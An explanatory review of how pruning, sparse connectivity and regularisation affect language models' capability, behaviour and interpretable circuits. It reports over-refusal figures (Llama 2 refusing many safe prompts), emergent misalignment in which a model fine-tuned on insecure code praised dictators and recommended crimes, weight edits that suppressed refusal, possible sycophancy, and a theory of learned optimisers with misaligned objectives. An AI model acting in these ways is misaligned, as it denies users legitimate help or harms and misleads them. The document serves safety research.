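# Reducing connectivity or raising regularisation in language models: effects on capability, behaviour and internal structure

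## What is removed, what is penalised, and how the effects are measured

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights, which are adjusted in many small steps during training on large amounts of text. Researchers can restrict the network by removing some of its connections, so that certain parts no longer pass information to others. They can also regularise it, which means adding a penalty or constraint to training that favours some solutions over others. Engineers have long used both methods, mostly to make models cheaper to run or less prone to memorising their training data. Safety researchers now use them to make models easier to understand, or to remove one unwanted behaviour while leaving the others unchanged.

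### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers*, Babariya (2026) trained small models, including one with 124 million weights, 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

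Each layer has two sublayers, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens. It has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query for the current token and a key and a value for every token it may read, and the match between query and key determines how much of each value the head copies to the current token. The MLP works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a weight matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are called neurons, and a neuron's value on a given input is its activation. One neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts because networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

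Neither sublayer overwrites the vector it reads. Each adds its result to it, and this running total is the residual stream. Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The final vector equals the original token's vector plus everything the attention modules and MLPs have added. A late layer can therefore use what an early layer added, even with a dozen layers in between. This additive structure also lets researchers look for circuits, which are small sets of connected parts that together carry out one task.

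### Where to cut connections

A researcher can cut single weights, links between tokens, or links between layers.

Pruning a weight means setting it to zero. Unstructured pruning can remove any weight in the model. According to *CAST* (2025), a paper on training sparse models, it often preserves performance even at high sparsity, but standard hardware gains little speed from irregularly scattered zeros. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or attention heads, which suits the hardware but often reduces performance considerably. Semi-structured pruning falls between the two and zeroes weights in a regular pattern, such as two in every group of four. The size of the unit removed also affects what a result can show. The models compared in Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) contain between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208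 neurons. Removing one MLP block therefore removes thousands of neurons at once, regardless of what each one does.

Information passes between tokens only through attention, so limiting which tokens a head can attend to cuts the links between them. In windowed attention, each token can attend to itself and the k tokens before it. This limit applies per layer, so information can travel further over several layers. With k = 1, it can travel one position in the first layer and six positions by the sixth. With k = 0, nothing passes between tokens, and the model must predict the next token from the current one alone. Babariya trained small models at several values of k.

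Connectivity between layers can be reduced in two nearly opposite ways. Deleting the term h from the first equation above leaves h′ = Attn(h), so information from earlier layers can continue only through the attention module. Babariya removed these identity paths separately around attention and around the MLP. Deleting a whole layer instead keeps h and drops both sublayers, so the residual stream continues unchanged and later layers miss one set of additions. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) did this to four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*. There is no reason to expect a model to tolerate the two operations equally well.

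Ablation is a looser term for switching off part of a model to see what changes. It often lasts only for the length of a test, and the experimenter may replace the part's activations with their average instead of setting them to zero.

### What a penalty acts on

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts. Regularisation commonly adds a second term:

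total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The factor λ sets the strength. As it grows, training gives up more accuracy on the task in exchange for a smaller penalty.

The penalty can act on the weights themselves. An L2 penalty sums their squares, which shrinks large weights the most and leaves many small ones in place. An L1 penalty sums their absolute values and pushes equally on small and large weights, so many end at exactly zero. An L0 penalty counts the nonzero weights, which is the most direct way to penalise them, but the count has no useful gradient, so practical methods approximate it. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, is so common that comparison models usually have it too. "More regularisation" therefore tends to mean more than the usual amount, and seldom means adding it to a model that had none. Babariya's runs, for instance, all use a weight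 decay of 0.1 and dropout, which zeroes a random share of activations (here 10 or 20%) at each training step.

A penalty on activations applies the same formulas as a weight penalty, but to the values that neurons take for each input. An L1 penalty on activations leaves few neurons active at a time, although the weights may stay dense. An activation penalty can also discourage the model from using one direction in the residual stream that researchers have linked to a trait.

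Most penalties on outputs are KL penalties. If the model assigns probability p to each possible next token and a reference model assigns q, the KL divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens, which is zero only when the two models agree. The reference is usually the model before fine-tuning, so the penalty keeps the model's outputs close to the original ones on the prompts it covers. It does not directly constrain the model's internals, since two networks can compute the same probabilities in different ways. KL divergence is also useful outside training. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) used it to set the strength of some of their weight edits, balancing the intended effect against changes in the model's outputs on harmless prompts.

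Penalties act only during training, so they are applied either in pretraining, the long first phase on general text, or in fine-tuning, a shorter phase on chosen examples. Pruning can also be done outside training. *PermLLM* (2025), a paper on a pruning method, distinguishes pruning before, during and after training. Methods for pruning a trained model search for a set of weights whose removal changes the outputs least on some sample text. Many researchers then "heal" the pruned model with a short fine-tuning run.

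The timing of a restriction changes what an experiment can show. Cutting a connection in a trained model shows what the model relied on, because its computations developed with all connections in place. A model trained under the restriction from the start may arrive at a different solution, so its score indicates what a network can learn without that connection. Results from a healed model, which is trained further after the cut, reflect a mixture of reliance on the connection and learning without it.

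### Measuring capability

The most general measure is validation loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token in text it has not trained on. Babariya's smallest intact model, which predicts Shakespeare one character at a time, has a loss of about 1.50. This is equivalent to choosing among 4.5 equally likely characters, while guessing uniformly among all 65 characters would give a loss of 4.17. Losses are comparable only on the same text, split into the same tokens. Because the loss is an average over every token, a model can lose a skill that matters for few tokens with little effect on its loss.

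Multiple-choice tests are more specific. The tester usually checks which answer letter the model gives the highest probability, without having it write an answer. Tests with generated answers are stricter, because a single wrong token can make an answer wrong. Dhoka and colleagues required the exact final number in mathematics problems and the right function name and arguments in calls to software tools.

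Guessing earns nothing on tests of that kind, but on a four-option question it earns 25%. A fair comparison subtracts this chance floor first:

share retained = (score after − floor) / (score before − floor)

Suppose that pruning lowers a model's accuracy on four-option questions from 0.58 to 0.44. Random guessing would score 0.25, so the model's accuracy above chance falls from 0.33 to 0.19, and it retains 58% of its original margin. The raw ratio, 0.44 / 0.58, is 76%, which understates the damage.

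The gap between raw and corrected scores can be much wider. When Dhoka and colleagues removed two of the sixteen layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the model kept 76% of its raw score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The figure corrected for chance was −5%, so the pruned model did no better than guessing. This corrected figure is imprecise because the intact model scored only 0.32, and dividing by its 0.07 margin above chance magnifies the noise in a 300-question test. On tasks with generated answers, the damage was clear without correction, as the model kept 7% of its mathematics score and none of its function-calling score.

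### Measuring behaviour

Studies of pruning and fine-tuning measure refusal more readily than other behaviours. They need to test both unsafe and safe prompts, because a model that refuses everything is harmless but useless. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about killing a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. It sorts answers into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. An early Mistral model refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests.

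Averaging the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and the compliance rate on harmless ones into one balanced score hides whether a model refuses too much or too little. A model that always refuses and a model that never does both score 0.5, which is chance level. The average can mislead even well above that level. In the experiments by Dhoka and colleagues, the intact Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After pruning and one version of healing, it refused 50% and 6%, yet the balanced score only moved from about 0.73 to 0.72.

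A scorer that looks for refusal phrases will count gibberish from a damaged model as compliance. To avoid this, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier that gives a high harmfulness score only to answers that both comply and contain specific, relevant information.

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires that the behaviour appear on prompts and in content outside the fine-tuning domain, and that it not merely reflect lost capability.

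In the original experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the code by itself was not the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20% of answers in that experiment were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on a set of 48 that the experimenters had fixed in advance.

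Rates like these come from a second language model acting as judge, which scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and again for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) follows earlier work in counting an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. The coherence requirement excludes gibberish, so the rate for a badly damaged model may be based on a small and unrepresentative share of its answers.

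Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately to test how much can be learned from a single rate. The standard eight-question rate tracked the overall size of the change well (a rank correlation of 0.84) but was much poorer at identifying which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible shift. They also measured capability separately and flagged any model that lost more than five percentage points while its misalignment rose. This check matters even more for pruning and strong penalties, which often lower capability.

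### Four tests of a targeted change

A fall in an unwanted behaviour is weak evidence that an intervention acted on its cause, since almost any damage to the model could reduce the behaviour. The first thing to check is selectivity, which is how much the intervention changes its target compared with everything else. Barez and colleagues propose dividing the effect on the target by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. An intervention that affects the target and four controls equally scores 0.2, while one that affects only the target scores 1.

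Li and Subramani measured the selectivity of circuits across six tasks and five models. They used an attribution method to find a circuit for each task, then compared how much performance on a task fell when they removed its own circuit with how much it fell when they removed other tasks' circuits. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered performance by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the others. For circuits of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. With a second attribution method, the differences were 5.4 and 26.8 points.

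A random control tests whether removing an equal number of arbitrary parts would have had the same effect. Li and Subramani chose their random parts from outside the circuit and matched its mix of heads and MLP blocks. On most tasks, removing the whole-component circuits did far more harm than removing the random set, so the circuits passed this test even though they failed on selectivity. Passing shows that the removed parts were important, possibly to everything the model does.

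Removals of equal size can also do unequal damage. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), a study of how well model activations predict brain activity, describes a core set of parameters whose removal severely damaged language modelling in general. It proposes a control that matches the overall loss of performance and varies only which parameters are removed. A comparable control for a penalty would apply it at the same strength to a random direction or to unrelated data.

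Testing on unseen cases shows whether a change is general or fits only the examples used to design it. Orgad and colleagues chose weights to prune using one category of harmful request and tested on another, after removing prompts that belonged to both. The same concern applies to healing. Dhoka and colleagues healed their models on data close to the test material, and they caution that the recovery may be smaller on other tasks of the same kind.

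Durability is whether the change survives further training. Glass and colleagues express it as the share of the original effect that remains, where 1 means the change is fully kept and 0 means the starting behaviour has fully returned. When they edited the weights of Llama-3.2-3B to suppress refusal, its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 0.97 to 0.08. The rate rose back to 0.63 after ordinary fine-tuning on data in which about one example in a thousand was a refusal. The share preserved is therefore (0.97 − 0.63) / (0.97 − 0.08), or 0.38. Yet across all their models, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit to the weights. Refusal had returned by some means other than reversing the edit, so establishing durability requires retesting the behaviour rather than inspecting the edited weights.

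Some apparent relapse may be unrelated to the intervention. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) examined training meant to stop models from following cues in the prompt. After 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the Gemma models appeared to have lost 19 to 45% of their improvement, but the untreated model had also become more prone to follow cues. Once that drift was subtracted, none of the training methods showed a relapse on Gemma that was distinguishable from the variation between training runs.

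## Why fewer connections or stronger penalties might change a model: theory

Theories about restricted networks mostly describe which solutions a restriction favours or discourages. The clearest results concern single weights, linear networks and toy models. There is less evidence that the same mechanisms operate in full language models, and for some mechanisms there is none.

### How L1 and L2 penalties shrink a weight

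Suppose the task alone would set a weight w to a value a. A simple loss with its minimum at a is ½(w − a)². Adding a penalty moves the minimum towards zero by an amount that depends on the penalty's shape.

Suppose the loss for a weight w is ½(w − a)², where a is the value it would take without a penalty. An L2 penalty of strength 0.5 adds ½ × 0.5 × w². At the minimum the slope is zero, so (w − a) + 0.5w = 0 and w = a/1.5. Every weight therefore shrinks by a third, whatever its size. An L1 penalty of the same strength adds 0.5 × |w|. For positive w the slope is (w − a) + 0.5, which gives w = a − 0.5, so every weight shrinks by 0.5. If a is smaller than 0.5, the weight stops at exactly zero, because the penalty would push a negative weight back up. An L0 penalty adds 0.5 for any nonzero weight. Keeping w = a then adds 0.5 to the total and setting w to zero adds ½a², so the weight stays unchanged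 if a is larger than 1.

| Penalty, strength 0.5 | Task prefers 2 | Task prefers 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1.33 | 0.2 |
| L1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| L0 | 2 | 0 |

When an L1 penalty sets a weight to zero, it removes a connection. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) compares this to a search over network architectures that ordinary gradient training can carry out.

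This calculation treats the weight in isolation. In a real network, the best value for one weight depends on the others, and the L2 result no longer holds when the network multiplies two penalised weights together.

### Why weight decay can lower the rank of attention

Suppose that the network uses only the product w = ab, and that training penalises ½(a² + b²). Many pairs give the same product at different cost. For w = 1, the pair (1, 1) costs 1 and the pair (2, 0.5) costs 2.125. In general,

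½(a² + b²) = ½(|a| − |b|)² + |ab|

The squared term on the right is never negative, and it is zero when a and b have the same size, so the smallest possible penalty for a given product w is |w|. An L2 penalty on the two factors therefore acts as an L1 penalty on their product. At strength 0.5, a product that would be 0.3 without the penalty becomes exactly zero.

The same holds for matrices, with singular values in place of w. Any matrix splits into independent parts, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. Each part's strength is its singular value, and the matrix's rank is the number of parts with nonzero strength. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved that an L2 penalty on two multiplied matrices has the same local minima as a penalty on the sum of the product's singular values. In an idealised version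 of gradient training, the gap between the two penalties also closes exponentially fast, so the pressure towards low rank begins long before training converges.

In the exact solution for a two-layer linear network, every singular value up to the penalty strength λ becomes zero, and every larger one falls by λ. If the task requires singular values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, a penalty strength of 0.4 leaves 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the rank drops from five to three. The same penalty on a single matrix would only multiply it by 1/(1 + λ), without changing its rank.

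Attention contains two products of this kind. The match between tokens depends on the query matrix multiplied by the key matrix, and what a head copies depends on the value matrix multiplied by an output matrix. Ordinary weight decay should therefore prune whole directions from an attention head, even without an explicit sparsity penalty. Common optimisers apply decay as a separate step rather than as a term in the loss, but Kobayashi and colleagues showed that, under simplifying assumptions, this has the same end points as an L2 penalty of a different strength.

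When Kobayashi and colleagues trained models of 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, stronger weight decay lowered the rank of both products but had little effect on capability. With MLP decay fixed at 0.1, perplexity (the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to choose among) was 11.72 without attention decay, 11.67 at a decay of 0.1 and 11.70 at 0.25. These differences are close to the noise between runs. They also found that paired attention matrices in Llama 2 have nearly equal norms, as the theory predicts. This is consistent with a pressure towards low rank but does not show how far the rank fell.

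Later work suggests the effect may be small at ordinary settings. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in models of about a billion parameters, the usual decay of 0.1 leaves both the query-key and value-output products close to full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but barely changed the value-output product. The derivation predicts the right direction, but whether a given decay removes any singular values depends on how strongly the data support each one.

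### Superposition and interference

Rank limits how many directions a part of the network can use, but a network can still store more concepts than it has directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each input is a list of features, most of them zero. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector, then tries to reconstruct the list using a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

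In the smallest case, the network must fit two features, x₁ and x₂, into one number. Suppose each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The network can store h = x₁ − x₂, then read x₁ back as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h). If only x₁ is present, h = 1 and the outputs are correctly 1 and 0. If only x₂ is present, h = −1 and the outputs are correctly 0 and 1. If both are present, they cancel and both outputs are 0, an error called interference.

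Whether superposition is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each feature is 1 when it appears and 0 otherwise, and appears independently with probability p. Superposition gives a squared error of 2 when both appear, or 2p² on average. Storing only x₁ and always outputting 0 for x₂ gives an average error of p. If each feature appears in 1% of inputs, the average errors are 0.0002 and 0.01, so superposition's error is fifty times smaller. If each appears in 80%, the errors are 1.28 and 0.8, so storing only x₁ is better.

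Elhage and colleagues saw the same shift in trained networks with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap, so an active feature adds about 0.31 of its strength to the reading of each neighbour, and the network has to filter out this false signal.

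Language has many rare features, such as the names of obscure people, so superposition probably lets a model of fixed size do much more. In the toy networks, an L1 penalty on the hidden activations removed superposition but raised the loss. Elhage and colleagues expected the increase to be large in real models with a fixed number of neurons.

Weight decay can also reduce superposition by making the network drop features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*) studied a similar toy model with 1,000 features and at most 100 dimensions. Under strong decay, the network represented only about as many features as it had dimensions. It kept the common features, and its error depended mostly on how often the dropped ones appeared. To get the strongest superposition, Liu and colleagues replaced decay with a term that pulls each feature's vector towards length 1. The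 decay strengths do not carry over directly to language models. Those models usually train with some decay, yet Liu and colleagues still found strong superposition in them.

Limiting connections instead affects how widely the network spreads each concept. A neuron needs 50 nonzero weights to read a concept spread over 50 entries of the residual stream, but only one to read a concept stored in a single entry. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) argues that limiting a neuron's connections therefore discourages spreading. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports this with evidence that many single weights in such models have a readable function. However, a limit on connections can rule out wide spreading and still allow features to share a number, as x₁ and x₂ do in the two-feature example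 above with only two incoming weights.

### Connections that help, do nothing or do harm

If concepts share directions, the connections between them must share directions too, so some pairs of concepts will be connected by accident. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They rewrote the model as a set of "virtual weights", the direct effects of each token, position or extracted feature on others and on the output. This expanded it to about 331 million numbers.

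At the end of the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to the output favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection worsens any prediction it affects, but it does little damage because other paths usually cancel it.

Turner and colleagues scored each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the output probabilities would change if the weight were removed, and helpfulness is how much the loss would rise. Large virtual weights were sometimes useful and sometimes harmful, so a weight's size was a poor guide to its function. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by 0.01, from about 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

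This suggests that a model can lose many connections without losing much capability, as long as the connections to remove are not chosen by size alone. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million virtual weights, roughly 17 times the model's original parameter count. In a random sample, almost half of the virtual weights helped on average. Removing interference therefore did not reveal a small, sparse program, and Turner and colleagues suspect that finding one would require a better choice of basic concepts.

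The result also does not transfer directly to ordinary pruning. A virtual weight is a product of the model's matrices, so changing a single real weight cannot remove one virtual weight without affecting others. The model was trained without weight decay, so the experiment did not test whether decay would have suppressed the harmful connections.

### Circuit efficiency and grokking

Weight decay may also influence which of two algorithms a network uses. The main evidence comes from grokking, in which a network first fits its training data perfectly but fails on new examples, then begins to get those right after much more training. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises the training examples and one that computes the general rule.

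Once a network answers every training example correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, which means larger output scores and, usually, larger weights. Weight decay pushes the weights back down. Together, these pressures favour the circuit that produces a given score with the smaller weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights), which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient circuit. Suppose two circuits give identical outputs, one with a norm of 10 and the other with a norm of 6. A penalty of half the squared norm is 50 for the first and 18 for the second. The task loss is the same for both, but training can lower the total loss by shifting weight from the first circuit to the second.

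Grokking also requires the general circuit to develop more slowly than the memorising one. In a simulation that met all the conditions, the loss on new examples fell late. The loss never fell when the general circuit was the less efficient of the two, and it fell from the start when both developed at the same speed.

The theory also predicts a critical dataset size, below which memorising the examples takes less weight than learning the general rule. This is because a memorising circuit needs more weight for every additional example, while a general rule needs the same amount for a hundred examples as for ten thousand. Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around as on a clock. They took networks that had already learned the rule and continued training them on small subsets of the same data. When the subset was below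 a certain size, accuracy on other sums fell to nearly zero.

The collapse occurred at the same dataset size whatever the strength of the weight decay, as the theory predicts. Stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits in proportion, so their ranking stays the same. In this setting, decay favoured the solution with the smaller penalty, and the amount of data determined whether that was the general one. Regularisation therefore does not always favour general solutions. Later comparisons of the weight norms of broad and narrow misaligned solutions use the same reasoning.

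The account is incomplete, since grokking also happens without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits. They caution that their explanation relies on a clean gap between two kinds of circuit. A language model combines many circuits, for spelling, grammar, facts and so on, with no such gap. Efficiency is also harder to define when none of these circuits fits the data perfectly.

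### Simplicity and learned optimisers

Some of the general rules a model might prefer may be dangerous. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers the possibility that training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. This objective is not guaranteed to match the one used in training.

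Hubinger and colleagues illustrate their argument about simplicity with a network that has to output a path through one long, complicated maze. The network could store every turn, or it could contain a procedure for solving mazes, which has a shorter description. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might find the general maze solver even when it uses only one maze. They list parameter regularisation and sparse connections among the sources of such a preference. On this view, more regularisation or fewer connections would make learned optimisers more likely.

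A pressure towards simplicity could also affect which objective a model learns. Many objectives fit the training data equally well, and some are likely to be simpler than the intended one. For example, if a network is trained to reach doors in mazes and every door is red, "reach something red" earns the same reward as "reach a door", and the network may learn either.

By the same paper's reasoning, other restrictions should have the opposite effect. Search takes many steps of computation, so a penalty on computing time should favour ready-made rules of thumb. Removing layers might have a similar effect, because it shortens the longest chain of steps in a transformer. However, an optimiser that did arise under a time penalty would be more likely to pursue a convenient proxy, because working out how to serve the true objective takes time. Reducing model size could make search more or less likely,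 since a small network has less room for a search procedure but is under more pressure to compress whatever it does.

Common penalties also do not measure description length. The weight 8 takes fewer digits to write than 0.73519, but its L2 penalty is 64, compared with about 0.54. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, trained networks on artificial languages with exact rules. Training with L1, L2 or no regularisation moved the networks away from perfect solutions even when they started there, while penalising the length of the network's description selected the perfect solutions. If small weights and short descriptions can favour different networks, an argument about short descriptions does not establish what weight decay will do. Description length is also awkward to use as a penalty, because it changes in jumps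 and so gives gradient methods little information about how to adjust the weights.

Hubinger and colleagues presented only theoretical considerations, because they expected learned optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also noted that the field had no precise, general definition of an optimiser, which makes the prediction hard to test. The direction of the effect is therefore still unknown.

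### Why a uniform penalty is hard to aim

A uniform penalty pulls on each weight according to the weight's value, not its function. In the L1 example, a weight that would be 0.3 without the penalty becomes zero whether it helps the model refuse a dangerous request or flatter the user. Hubinger and colleagues make a related point, describing selection through weight regularisation as "usually very coarse".

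Such a penalty can change behaviour only through how much weight, rank or connectivity each behaviour needs. A behaviour is at risk if it needs a lot of these and lowers the training loss only slightly, which is likely for rare skills and exceptions to rules. A behaviour that needs little can survive or even spread. For instance, always agreeing with the user may take less machinery than agreeing only when the user is right. If so, and if the training data seldom separate the two, a stronger penalty could make a model more sycophantic. If the model already needs a good check of the user's claims for other tasks, using it here may add almost nothing to the penalty, and a stronger penalty would then have little effect. Predicting which will happen requires knowing how much each behaviour needs in the particular model, and none of these theories provides that.

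## Models trained with few connections from the start

A model trained with few connections should be easier to interpret if a neuron with few connections cannot spread a concept widely. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by training transformers in which nearly all weights are zero and comparing their circuits with those of ordinary (dense) models. Their method differs from sparse attention, which limits the links between tokens, and from an L1 penalty on activations.

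Gao draws a related distinction in a post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activations are sparse when each feature is active only occasionally, and circuits are sparse when most features have no connection to most others. Sparse weights guarantee sparse circuits if the model's neurons and residual stream entries count as the features.

### Training under a limit on nonzero weights

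The models follow the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. They were trained on a 35-billion-token dataset of Python code written by larger language models.

At each training step, AdamW, a standard optimiser, first updates all the weights, including those currently at zero. The procedure then keeps the same fraction of entries in every matrix, choosing the largest by absolute size, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix contained only the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.05 and the limit were two, it would become 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. A zeroed weight can return at the next step if its update is larger than the smallest surviving weight.

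Training starts with a fully dense model, and the permitted fraction of nonzero weights falls linearly over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

This limit is a hard version of an L0 penalty. The models also train with an ordinary weight decay of 0.1. In a toy language task, Gao and colleagues compared the limit with a smooth approximation to the L0 penalty, and the approximation gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

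Training continues after every cut, so the remaining weights can adjust. This may make it less risky to select weights by size, which Turner and colleagues found to be a poor guide to usefulness in their dense one-layer model.

The models combine sparse weights with other design changes, so they do not isolate the effect of sparse weights. In most places within each layer, only the largest quarter of activations stay nonzero. Some activation sparsity improved the results, but too much worsened them. The models also include one dense table of which tokens tend to follow which, so that common pairs do not have to be stored in the sparse weights.

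### Extracting a circuit for one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens in a piece of Python. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The two versions of a prompt differ only in the opening mark, so the model has to use that mark to answer. In another task, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether `.add` or `+=` should follow the variable's name. Others involve counting nested brackets or telling a `for` loop from a `while` loop.

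For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They divided the model into nodes and edges. A node is one neuron, one query, key or value channel in an attention head, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

The search gives each node a mask, a number that keeps the node if it is positive and removes it otherwise. An optimiser adjusts the masks to minimise

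task loss + k × number of nodes kept

where k sets the price of a node. For the gradient, the optimiser uses the slope of a smooth curve in place of the on-off switch. This search found much smaller circuits than simply keeping the nodes with the highest estimated effect on the task.

Nodes are removed by mean ablation, which fixes each one at its average value over the pretraining data so that it no longer varies with the input. If a node is usually close to 0.3, later nodes may depend on that value as a constant, and setting it to zero instead would disturb them even when the node carries no information about the task.

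Gao and colleagues usually aimed for circuits with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. They measured interpretability mainly by the number of edges in the circuit, averaged across the tasks. They acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for how well a person can understand the circuit.

### Smaller circuits and their cost

A sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with similar pretraining loss. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since removing a circuit's few nodes and leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance.

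In a model of fixed size, having fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but reduces capability, as the pretraining loss rises. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights eases this trade-off, giving both a lower loss and smaller circuits. For example, if 1,000 neurons share 10,000 connections, each has ten. With 2,000 neurons and the same 10,000 connections, each has five, and training has many more possible connections to choose from.

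Gao and colleagues say that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is an unsolved problem. Training on more text lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

The larger obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of equal capability, in both training and use. This is partly because an H100, a common AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on the units that can skip scattered zeros. The zeros also save little compute during training, because the gradients and the optimiser's running averages remain dense. Many neurons also die during training, meaning they stop contributing anything.

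Better software could reduce the extra computation these networks need. But Gao and colleagues expect that networks with irregularly scattered zeros will never approach the efficiency of dense ones, and they conclude that training a frontier model this way is infeasible. They propose instead to build sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and look for patterns in them that larger dense models might share.

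### A circuit that closes a string

The clearest example is a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges that chooses between a single and a double quotation mark.

1. The opening token, a bracket followed by a quotation mark, writes its identity into the residual stream.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read it. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
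3. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the final token is roughly constant, so the head looks for an opening mark wherever it occurs and copies its type to the final token.
4. A positive copied value raises the probability of a closing double mark, and a negative one raises that of a closing single mark.

This is close to the program that a person might write, but the circuit is not fully isolated from the rest of the model. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses only nine of them. One of the nodes that carry the quote type also had a consistent meaning across the whole pretraining dataset. It was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose that node as a good example and note that others are less clean.

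They interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each, and picked those three because they looked simple. The second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens, and a later head tests whether the average exceeds a threshold.

Averaging is an unreliable way to count open brackets because the result shrinks as the text gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 100 give 0.02, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model, with nothing removed, makes this mistake. Stray open brackets in an earlier comment had the opposite effect, making it mistake a flat list for a nested one. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they count in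 a similar way.

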